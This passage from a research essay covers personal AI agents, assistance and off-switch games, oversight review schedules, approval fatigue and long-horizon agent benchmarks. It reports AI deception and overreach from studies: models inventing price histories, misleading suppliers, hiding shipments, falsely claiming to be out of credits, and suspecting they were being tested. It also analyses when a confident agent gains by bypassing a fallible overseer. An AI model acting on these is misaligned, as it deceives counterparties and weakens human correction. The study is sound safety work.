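Others object to the data behind the predictions. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that predicting a patient's wishes from those of similar people threatens the patient's autonomy, because the decision should reflect that person's own values. A model trained on the patient's own messages is meant to solve this, but as the title indicates, Marchegiani doubts that it can do much. Such a model does face a dilemma. If someone wrote to a friend that they would never want to live on a ventilator, a doctor could read the message without the model. If they never wrote anything of the kind, the model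 has to fill the gap with patterns from other people, which was the original objection. The dilemma is probably too simple, since a model can also combine many small hints that no relative has time to read. Park and colleagues found that their interviews stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that hospitals don't use these tools because of how they are designed. Most work like a technically sophisticated advance directive, with a few general preferences that are meant to apply everywhere, and ignore the setting, the timing and the people around the patient. After a severe brain injury, for example, a family may have to make a series of urgent decisions while the patient's outlook keeps changing.

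Another worry is that people with personal agents will end up consulting only a reflection of themselves. Lang thinks this depends on the person's values. An agent for someone who wants to be a more attentive father should send them back to their family. If someone's ideal is to need nobody, their agent could help them become very isolated, but Lang would blame the ideal rather than the agent. He is also not very worried about people with bad values, because he expects honest examination to weaken such values more often than it strengthens them, though he allows that developers could rule out the worst ones.

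Funer and Hempeler (2026) accept that predictions may help when a patient has left no guidance, but worry that enthusiasm for prediction will distract from helping people state their wishes while they can. A deliberate statement has more authority than even an accurate guess, because the person meant it as an instruction. They want more investment in digital tools that help people plan their care and complete directives. A personal agent would be well placed to help, since it could notice that a directive is 15 years old and that the person who wrote it has since been widowed, and suggest a time to review it.

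## Asking, checking and correcting over the years

An agent that offers to review a 15-year-old directive allows for the possibility that its instructions are wrong. *Assistance games* are a way of designing agents around that possibility. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the original version, in which a human and a robot play together. Both score points according to what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is at the start, so the robot has to learn it from what the human says and does.

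An assistance game makes correction useful to the agent, because an interruption is evidence that it has misunderstood the principal. An agent that takes "keep this person alive and well" as settled would treat the same interruption as an obstacle. The agent in an assistance game also has less reason to flatter. A chatbot trained on people's ratings does well by getting good ratings, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that an assistant in such a game is scored according to what the person really wants. However, the agent needs a model of how people react to it, and a poor model will lead it to the wrong conclusions.

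### The off-switch calculation

The best-known result about assistance games comes from *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). A robot considering an action can go ahead, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it continue or switches it off.

Suppose a personal agent is considering cancelling its principal's walking holiday because of a bad knee. It assigns a 60% chance to cancelling leaving the principal 10 points better off and a 40% chance to it leaving them 10 points worse off.

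- If it cancels without asking, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.
- If it drops the idea, the result is 0.
- If it asks, and the principal always answers correctly, it cancels only when that is the right thing to do. The expected result is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

Asking is therefore worth 4 points more than the best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, this advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad.

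Let p be the chance that the agent's plan is right, and let e be the chance that the principal gives the wrong answer. Asking is then worth 10(p − e) points and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). As long as p is at least one half, the advantage of asking is the difference, 10(1 − p − e).

| Agent's confidence in its plan | Principal never errs | Principal errs 10% of the time | Principal errs 30% of the time |
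|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −3 |

Asking helps only while the principal is less likely to be wrong than the agent. An agent that is certain gains nothing by asking even a perfect principal, and does worse by asking one who makes mistakes. The published model of human error is more favorable to asking than the one used here, because its humans make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Even in that model, a robot that is certain has no reason to defer to a human who sometimes errs.

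Making the agent doubt everything would leave it nearly useless. In the model, the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

A personal agent's incentive to defer to its principal weakens over time. After twenty years, the agent has good reason to be confident in its own judgment, and the principal may be making more mistakes than they used to. Both changes reduce the benefit of asking, so the agent has the least reason to defer when the principal is old and most dependent on it.

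The agent will also have other ways to find out what the principal wants, such as searching decades of messages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot learns only from the human's decision about the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that unequal knowledge causes trouble even when the human is perfectly rational. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, while the assistant knows which of the two systems the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

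| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best by approving only on the new system, which earns an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without permission. An assistant that can tell the person everything it knows can safely leave the decision to them, but a limited explanation can make the best assistant defer less.

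Most of this theory concerns a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to many steps, with the agent choosing at each step whether to act or ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves repeated interaction for future work, so the theory is least developed for the long relationship a personal agent would have with its user.

### What a question costs

The calculation above leaves out the time the principal spends answering questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistance game for language models that accounts for it. The agent lists its guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much better it could act afterwards. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the interruption. In the walking holiday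 example, the agent should ask if interrupting its principal subtracts less than 4 points.

In a test with household tasks, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked. Language models played the users, and real people might be less patient. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer, which suggests that more reasoning may not make an agent more careful.

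When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, asking them first often had no benefit. This would apply to a large share of a personal agent's errands. For example, the agent can book a table for seven and let the user change it to eight.

### Reviewing an incomplete goal

Asking about single errands won't show the agent that its goal leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied two remedies for incomplete goals in the model behind the four-attribute example.

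The simpler remedy is an agent that keeps everything outside its goal unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain for the principal. In the four-attribute example, however, such an agent can do nothing, because friendship and independence already use 92 of the 100 units of supply and health and safety use the other 8. Welfare stays at 17.6. The agent would also have to protect things nobody had listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

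The other remedy is for the principal to check the current state at fixed intervals and keep the proxy, replace it, or switch the agent off. These reviews guarantee nothing if the agent can be wasteful. It might wreck a friendship for a tiny gain in health the day after a review, so the only sure way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes resources from an unlisted attribute only to put them into a listed one.

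If the agent is efficient, the principal should list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where the next unit of time or money does the most good. By Theorem 3, any improvement in this proxy also improves welfare as long as the agent stays close enough to its starting point. The principal must therefore review the agent before it moves too far, so an agent that works twice as fast needs review twice as often.

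Suppose the agent now raises health and safety by half a point a year, twice the earlier pace. "Health and safety" is the right list at first, because an extra unit does more than three times as much good there as in friendship. Welfare peaks at 20 after six years. If the first review comes at year ten, health and safety are at 7 and welfare has fallen to 16, below the principal's starting level.

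Reviews every five years would not prevent this. At year five, welfare is at its highest so far, 19.9, and health is still slightly more worthwhile than friendship, so the principal renews the goal in good faith. By the next review, welfare has fallen to 16.

| Year of review | Health and safety, each | Welfare | Years until welfare falls below this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17.6 | 9.6 |
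| 2 | 3 | 18.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 19.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

The safe interval between checks shrinks as the principal's life gets better, but most people would probably check a new agent often and then relax once it had proved itself. Yearly reviews would be enough here if the principal asks the right question. "Would I give up another evening with friends for more of this?" comes closer to measuring sensitivity than "Am I better off than last year?", which the principal would still honestly answer yes to at year five.

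Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the two remedies together lead to the best possible result. At each review, the principal lists the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others fixed. In the first of the example's two rounds, the agent trades friendship for health until both are at 5, which brings welfare to 18.8. In the second, it does the same with independence and safety, which brings welfare to 20. A late review would do no harm, because the goal now includes both sides of each trade and the agent stops by itself.

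This requires a lot from the principal. In the model, the principal can tell the agent about only a few attributes at a time but knows how much a little more of each would be worth. The principal who wrote the nine-term goal lost their independence because they hadn't thought of it, and a review would help only if something reminded them of it.

### Why a check needs outside information

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, proves two limits on using software to do the checking.

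Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can tell, for every agent, whether the agent will keep its goal forever. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. They imagine an agent that runs another program in the background, keeps its goal while that program is running, and switches to a different goal if the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether such agents will keep their goals could also tell whether any program will stop, which is impossible.

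This is less discouraging for a personal agent than it sounds, because the theorem covers an unlimited future and requires a correct answer for every agent in a class that includes these odd ones. For the agents in the proof, which are deterministic and act in a fixed environment, simulation can check any finite period, including thirty years. The practical obstacle is that nobody can simulate the principal's next thirty years exactly.

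The other limit matters more here. It rests on two assumptions:

- Two situations are possible in which the agent's complete internal record is identical, but the agent has kept its goal in one and drifted in the other.
- The checker sees only that record.

The checker must then give the same verdict in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. More checkers that read the same record don't help. Only information from outside the record can distinguish the two situations, and Li and colleagues call the point where it enters an *anchor*. For example, a reference in a paper can look perfect whether or not the cited work exists, so a reader has to look outside the paper to find out.

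Suppose an agent's log shows that it declined forty invitations and the principal replied "fine" each time. The principal may enjoy quiet evenings, or may have stopped believing that objecting helps. The log would be the same either way, but an old friend could probably find out by talking to them. Li and colleagues stress that someone has to establish the first assumption for each deployment. That seems easy when the goal is as vague as "well".

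#### How far apart the checks can be

Suppose each step is right with a probability of at least p, provided that all the earlier steps were right. To keep the chance of a fully correct stretch at or above some target τ, the longest stretch between checks is

L = ln(τ) / ln(p), rounded down.

With 95% accuracy per step and a target of 50%, L is 13, because 0.95 to the 13th power is about 0.51 and a 14th step lowers it to 0.49. L depends heavily on both numbers. It rises to 68 if accuracy is 99% and the target stays at 50%, and falls to 2 if accuracy stays at 95% and the target is 90%.

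At three errands a day, a check every 13 steps means one about every four days. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time could go more than seven months between checks with the 50% target, but only five weeks with a 90% target.

Checks also miss some errors. Li and colleagues give an example in which each check corrects 99% of errors. With a check every 13 errands, thirty years would need about 2,500 checks, and roughly a dozen would let an error through. That is acceptable if a later check can repair the damage. These figures are all illustrative, and the real accuracy of the agent and the checks has to be measured on the arrangement itself.

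### What people do when an agent keeps asking

The theory so far assumes that the principal reads the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't reading the prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

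An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic published the results to support making that check the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. People guarding their own savings would probably do better, but they may still tire in the same way.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of 290 reports about agents and files to automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. An agent that treats every "yes" as evidence of what its principal wants can therefore learn the wrong preferences, and asking a principal who approves everything has the same result as acting without permission.

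People without software backgrounds have similar trouble. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the task.

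Another group, which first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information, blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved 67% of the overreach the agent asked about. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, though the experiment can't confirm that. The nine-term goal depends on the same kind of rule, since the agent must ask before declining an invitation.

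Asking for approval of every action could be less safe than asking less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets worse. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it shows what fatigue could do but doesn't measure how quickly people tire.

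A few well-timed checks during a task seem to suit people better than a single check at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) timed the checks with a model that resembles how railway track inspections are planned. Of 48 people who supervised agents on multi-step tasks lasting minutes, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, and the tasks took 13.5% less time with them.

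Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may just be because plans give people more to disagree with, but that is useful too. Someone who would let an agent decline a hundred dinner invitations one at a time might well object to a plan for the year that includes "about two evenings out a month".

### Slow changes and permanent ones

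A request can look harmless on its own when the harm depends on what came before it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the agent has copied the raw invoices into the file.

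Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge such requests. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe ones. Showing the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. People approved 24% when the same facts came with a sentence stating the combined effect, but the study was too small to show that the sentence itself helped. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with the sentence and without it.

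For the personal agent, this means replacing "Decline Friday's dinner?" with something like "You've gone out twice since March, and you used to go out every week. Decline Friday's dinner?" The comparison has to go back many years, because a yearly review that looks only at the previous year could miss a slow decline every time. If evenings out fall by 5% a year, a principal who starts with 100 a year has 95 the next year, a drop that hardly seems worth discussing. After thirty years they have about 21.

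Some steps can't be corrected later. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) defines a *goal-losing* step as one that moves the agent from a state where its goal is still reachable to one where it isn't. Li and colleagues recommend a check before any serious irreversible action, whatever the regular schedule. That works for selling the house or agreeing to surgery, but it is harder when the agent can't tell that a step is permanent. If the principal's brother is dying and nobody has told the agent, it can't distinguish declining a visit from declining any other appointment. The agent therefore has good reason to ask about family visits more often than the value of any one visit would suggest.

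### When the principal can't answer

Over thirty years, the principal may well become too ill to answer at some point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the toddler would use it badly, but the parents would still want somebody to have one. For an adult who can no longer decide, the correction could come from a guardian such as the sister in the nine-term goal, from an instruction the principal wrote earlier, or from a digital twin.

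If the principal is unconscious for three weeks after an accident, a written instruction is probably enough. The agent can pay the bills, renew prescriptions and postpone whatever can wait. Postponing is especially valuable here because the principal will soon be able to answer for themselves.

Dementia is a harder case. Suppose the principal has dementia at 81, and a new drug would slow their decline but require one day a month in hospital. At 60 they wrote that they preferred a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital. Their digital twin gives a 70% chance that they would refuse the drug. Their sister takes them to the first appointment and finds that they enjoy the outing and like the nurses.

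The written instruction has authority because the principal chose it deliberately, and it would plainly rule out a permanent move to a hospital. It doesn't settle whether twelve days a year count as life "in hospital", and it can't take account of the nurses.

The twin can answer any question immediately, as often as needed, and may predict the principal's choices better than relatives do. But it has a serious weakness as a check on the agent if it learns from the agent's own records, as in the loop of declined invitations, because it is then one more checker relying on the same record. A twin built when the principal was 45 and stored separately would be a better test of whether the agent had drifted, but a worse guide to what the principal wants at 81. Li and colleagues also distinguish information about a goal from the authority to revise it, and the twin's forecasts provide only information.

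The guardian is the only one of the three who can visit the person and see how they react. A person with dementia may be unable to judge an investment but still show clearly who they want in the room. The agent and the guardian should keep treating such reactions as evidence, even when they no longer treat them as instructions.

Guardians also guess wrong and approve things out of habit, and they may stand to inherit or die before the person does. The off-switch calculation can favor ignoring them. If the agent is 75% confident and the sister, as guardian, is wrong 40% of the time, the advantage of asking her is 10 × (1 − 0.75 − 0.4), or −1.5 points. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in work by Milli and colleagues, where an agent acting on its own good model of an imperfect human can do better than one that obeys.

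Her authority should therefore be a fixed rule in the software around the agent, even if average results are somewhat worse. The 75% is the agent's own estimate, and she is most needed when that estimate is wrong. The best arrangement for dementia is probably a guardian who decides within the limits of the written instruction and forms her own view before consulting the twin, so that she doesn't simply approve its answer. Large payments should need a second person's approval, in case the guardian is no more trustworthy than the man with the roof.

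The order reverses when the principal dies. A written instruction becomes the strongest source, because the principal's wishes can no longer change and the law already provides wills and executors to carry them out. A twin becomes the most dangerous source, because it would keep producing new wishes for someone who no longer has any, and nobody could contradict it from experience. An agent that followed it could go on managing the money for decades. The written goal should require the agent to keep essential bills paid until the executor takes over, then hand over its records and stop.

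## Testing agents in simulated years

A written goal, a digital twin and a guardian may each help keep an agent acting on its principal's values until the principal dies, but testing them on real people would take decades. A simulation can cover the same decades much faster and repeat them with a different agent. It can also run the same life without any agent, which no real trial can do.

### How a long simulation works

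The *world model* determines what happens after each action. It can consist of coded rules, as in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and its sales depend on the day of the week, season, weather and price. Coded rules take little compute and are consistent, but they can't produce events that nobody programmed. A language model can instead write each event, as in *LifeKeeper Diaries*. It might add a sister's wedding that the designers never planned, but it might also describe her as single two years later, and it keeps no exact figure for the principal's health. A reasonable compromise is to track the numbers with coded rules and have a language model write the emails and play the people.

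How a simulation advances time determines how much of each year the agent acts in. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulated town in real time for fifteen days. The year-long task in *StoreBench* (2026) gives an agent one session per simulated day to run a shop, with twelve operations per session.

A run of Vending-Bench 2 simulates one year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, with models producing 60 to 100 million tokens on average. At that rate, simulating thirty years of one person's life would take 1.8 to 3 billion tokens. Skipping the quiet weeks would avoid most of that output, but it would also skip many of the errands and compactions during which an agent's goal can drift.

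A test of a personal agent also needs a simulated principal. For the SentinelBench test, Microsoft wrote 100 synthetic personas, each with a biography and matching profiles in ten simulated apps. The agent works for one of them, Chris Taylor, who is the same person in every app. In 20 of the 100 tasks, the agent should do nothing. These tasks catch agents that always report success just before the end. A thirty-year test would need a persona who also ages and changes their mind.

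Designers can add *shocks*, such as an illness or a bankrupt supplier, to see how the agent copes. They usually run each test several times, because an agent may do well once by luck. A *seed* is a number from which the program generates its random events, so agents tested with the same seed face the same ones. The seed doesn't control live data, though. Emergence World uses real weather and news from New York, which researchers have to turn off to repeat a run exactly.

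The designers of a test also have to choose how to score the agent. That score is another proxy for the person's values, so it can leave out something the person cares about, just as the goal being tested can.

### Comparing a life with and without the agent

A *no-agent baseline* is the same simulated world run without the agent. The figures below are invented to show why this baseline matters. They give a principal's wellbeing at age 75, scored out of 100, in four simulated lives.

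| Life | With the agent | Without the agent | Effect of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good luck throughout | 78 | 84 | −6 |
| Divorce at 50 | 66 | 61 | +5 |
| Cancer at 57 | 45 | 32 | +13 |
| Long unemployment | 58 | 59 | −1 |

The agent did the most harm in the lucky life and the most good in the life with cancer. Without the baseline, the lucky life looks like its greatest success and the life with cancer like its worst failure.

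Only a simulation can show what a 75-year-old would have wanted after thirty years without the agent. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) bases a forecasting test on the strategy game Freeciv, partly because questions about what would have happened otherwise are hard to score in the real world, where outcomes also arrive slowly and extreme events are rare.

Using the same seed for both lives also reduces the number of runs needed. If wellbeing varies between lives with a standard deviation of σ, and its correlation between the two versions of a life is ρ, the difference between them has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). Suppose σ is 10 points and the agent's true effect is 2 points. With unrelated lives (ρ = 0), estimating the effect with a standard error of 1 point takes 200 lives with the agent and 200 without. If ρ is 0.9, 20 pairs give the same standard error.

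Two simulated lives with the same seed can still have different chance events. Many programs draw random numbers in order from a single list, so if the agent books one extra appointment, every later event gets a different number, and a flood may hit only one of the two lives. Designers can avoid this by giving each kind of event its own list, with one number per date. Suppose a heart attack happens when that year's heart-attack number is below the principal's risk, and the number is 0.031. If the risk is 4% without the agent and 2.5% with it, the attack happens only in the life without the agent, so the agent gets credit for preventing it.

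"No agent" also needs a definition that distinguishes it from an idle agent. A principal with no agent pays their own bills, but one with an idle agent may assume the agent is handling the bills and end up worse off than with no agent.

#### The Steward's Paradox

*The Steward's Paradox* (2026) applies this comparison to very long simulations. It uses SagaBench, a test from a one-person company in Stockholm in which an AI agent is in charge of a world for up to about 120 simulated years. The score compares the result with a run of the same world, from the same seed, without an agent. Choosing not to act counts as a decision like any other.

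Across 23 models and 2,415 runs, about 6.5% of runs ended worse than if the agent had done nothing, with an uncertainty range of 2.4% to 11.1%. Doing better than inaction is a low bar, since an agent could do so and still waste most of its opportunities.

The paper then sorted new worlds into fragile and stable ones before any model ran in them. Agents left 17.4% of the fragile worlds worse off (range 10.6% to 24.8%), compared with 3.5% of the stable ones (0.5% to 7.5%). This suggests that much of the risk comes from the situation rather than the model. The paper does not rank the models, because rankings from a single test changed when recalculated on different halves of the data.

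SagaBench agents run a whole world rather than one person's affairs, so the percentages are weak evidence about personal agents. The pattern may still be relevant because, compared with a healthy 45-year-old, a frail 80-year-old with one close friend and few savings is probably more like a fragile world, and has less room for an agent's mistakes.

### Running a business for a year

In the best-known long tests, an agent runs a business. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, dates the original Vending-Bench by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson to February 2025. In that test, a run could start to fail after the agent made a simple mistake, such as misreading a delivery schedule.

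In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location. The run ends early if the agent can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

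GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. In the same month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5. Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best score.

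The leading models no longer seem to break down over a simulated year. Andon Labs found that they use their tools at a steady rate, show no sign of getting worse, and are good at finding low prices. How a model approaches the test can also affect its score. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model suspected all year that it was in a test, remembered details from the benchmark's paper, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trick. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and haggled weakly.

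The bank balance doesn't show how the agent made the money. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. This behavior is closer to the problem of an incomplete goal, because the goal left out honesty. It isn't goal drift, since the agents were doing what their instructions asked. A personal agent told to look after someone's savings could treat that person's plumber the same way.

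#### Is length the difficulty?

An agent can do badly in a year-long test for reasons other than the test's length. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models run a simulated startup for a year, with three seeds each. Only three models consistently finished with more than their starting $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with an average of $1.27 million. Some models failed by taking on too much work at once, which would probably hurt a business within a month.

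*CEO-Bench* (2026) tested the effect of length by shortening its company simulation from 500 days to 50. Every model still finished with less cash than it started with, even though it was told to maximize cash over the shorter period. Fifty days leave little time for an investment to pay off, but the result suggests many mistakes were unrelated to long-term planning.

In *StoreBench*, six of the seven models scored higher over a full year than on short tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.976, compared with 0.764 for a reference strategy. Muse Spark 1.2 came last on the short tasks with 0.387 but scored 0.862 over the year. The yearly and short-task scores aren't directly comparable, because the yearly runs had no scripted shocks and used a different scaffold.

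The scaffold can greatly affect an agent's results. *CEO-Bench* tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a minimal scaffold and in their makers' own coding products. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day in the coding products and did worse. A test of a personal agent should therefore use the product that the principal would have, including its memory and reminders.

The exception in *StoreBench* was Gemini 3.8 Flash. In four of its nine attempts, it wrote that a background process was running the shop, then waited. Those attempts averaged about 0.1, while the other five averaged 0.799, so an average of all nine describes neither group well. An agent managing a principal's life would fail in the same way if it assumed that someone else was renewing the principal's heart medication.

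### The same town with different models

*Emergence World* focuses more on what happens to a society of agents than on whether they get a job done. Each town has ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The agents keep diaries, record their relationships and vote on new laws. They die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

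Akkil and colleagues gave five towns the same rules, roles and starting conditions. A single model ran all ten agents in each of four towns, and the fifth used a mixture of models.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes (theft, violence and arson) | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, rising throughout | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Many, until everyone died within four days | 4 |
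| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Many, then levelling off | 12 |

Someone who looked only at crimes would have missed problems in two of the towns. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crimes, but all its agents died. They acted but didn't coordinate, and they never voted on anything. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, even excluding 11 that were part of experiments within the simulation. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless others helped, while the records showed that it still had some.

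Agents also behaved differently when they lived with agents built on other models. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions when living only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves and three in 8,168 actions (0.04%) in the mixed town, too few to show that the other agents influenced them. A personal agent will spend much of its time dealing with other people's agents, so a test that includes only the agent and its principal may give the wrong impression of how it will behave.

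The study used cheaper models and reports one representative run per town, though repeated runs had the same broad outcomes. Akkil and colleagues also note that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, which makes early warning look feasible. Early warning may work for problems like arson, but in the four-attribute example, an agent with an incomplete goal can take exactly the same path as a good one for twelve years.

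### Agents that rewrite their own values

An agent's working goal may be easier to track if the agent has to write it down. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave each of 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a second copy that it could edit. The characters lived on a grid where they needed water to survive. After collecting enough important memories, a character compared the two profiles and decided whether to revise the editable one.

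In nine runs of up to 300 steps, the characters added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, with 27, concerned self-deception and included "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". In a separate study, Ng and colleagues varied how much memory a character needed before it could reflect. Five characters changed their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest.

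Ng and colleagues do not interpret the new boundaries as moral growth. The test measures how characters describe themselves, which may not affect what they do. Showing a model two versions of a profile may suggest that it ought to have changed, and its training may favour this sort of language. Ng and colleagues have not yet done the run needed to test these explanations, in which the model would have no assigned character.

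Most characters also died early. In the three runs with one particular seed, three of the 25 characters survived in the easiest condition and none survived in the other two, although a scripted agent with perfect navigation lasted all 300 steps. The character Hale revised its profile five times in one run but died before its first reflection in six others. An agent that dies early because it is bad at finding water therefore leaves very little evidence about its values.

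The software saves the editable profile at fixed intervals, whether or not the character has just changed it. Researchers could usefully do the same with a personal agent, saving its description of its principal every year to see when "enjoys parties, tires easily" became "prefers to stay in".

### Competence, fidelity and effect

These tests variously measure the agent's *competence* (how well it does a job), its *fidelity* (whether it keeps to its stated goal), and its *effect* (what difference it makes to the world).

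| Test | Simulated time | Compared with | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | Other models | Competence |
| *StoreBench* | 1 year | A reference strategy | Competence |
| The simulated investment fund | 30 quarters | The same agent without pressure | Fidelity |
| MicroVerse | Up to 300 steps | Each character's original profile | Self-description |
| Emergence World | 15 days | The same town with other models | Effect, and obedience to rules |
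| SagaBench | Up to about 120 years | The same world with no agent | Effect |

A personal agent could do well on two of the three and still fail its principal. It might handle every errand competently and follow "keep this person alive and well" exactly as written, yet leave the principal lonelier than they would have been without it.

### A test for "keep this person alive and well"

Nobody seems to have published a simulation of one person's later life in which an agent acts for them. The following design combines parts of the existing tests. It follows the person from age 45 to 75 and tracks five things.

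| Variable | What changes it | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Age, illness, exercise and treatment | Watch readings and test results |
| Money | Work, spending, luck and fraud | All accounts |
| Friendships | Time together, and neglect | The calendar and messages |
| Independence | Practice, which stops when the agent takes over a task | Almost nothing |
| Wishes | Events, habits and the agent's influence | What the principal says and chooses |

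The simulation's code stores the principal's wishes as weights, such as 0.3 for friendship and 0.2 for independence, and calculates welfare from them. The agent has no access to the weights. A language model plays the principal and receives the current weights in its instructions. This model should come from a different company than the agent's model, because two copies of one model may share assumptions about a good life and so communicate too easily.

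The simulated principal shouldn't be perfectly candid. Like real people, they should sometimes say "fine" because they are tired, or approve a request without reading it.

#### Shocks and changes of mind

| Age | What happens | What researchers look for |
|---|---|---|
| 48, then every five years | A new model takes over | Whether instructions survive the handover and bad habits don't |
| 50 | The principal divorces | Whether the agent helps them keep their friends |
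| 55 | They say they now care more about company than work | Whether the agent acts on it |
| 57 | Six months of cancer treatment, then recovery | Whether temporary restrictions end |
| 60 | Six months of depression | Whether the agent mistakes it for a lasting change |
| 66 | They start to value comfort over a longer life but don't mention it | Whether the agent notices, or asks |
| 72 | A charming visitor needs money for his roof | Whether the agent protects them without taking over |

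The dates should vary between lives, so that developers can't train an agent to expect a divorce at 50. The simulated lives should also include long stretches in which nothing happens and the agent does best to leave the principal alone, as in the SentinelBench tasks that call for no action. Some lives should leave out the changes at 55 and 66, to show how the agent serves a principal whose wishes stay the same.

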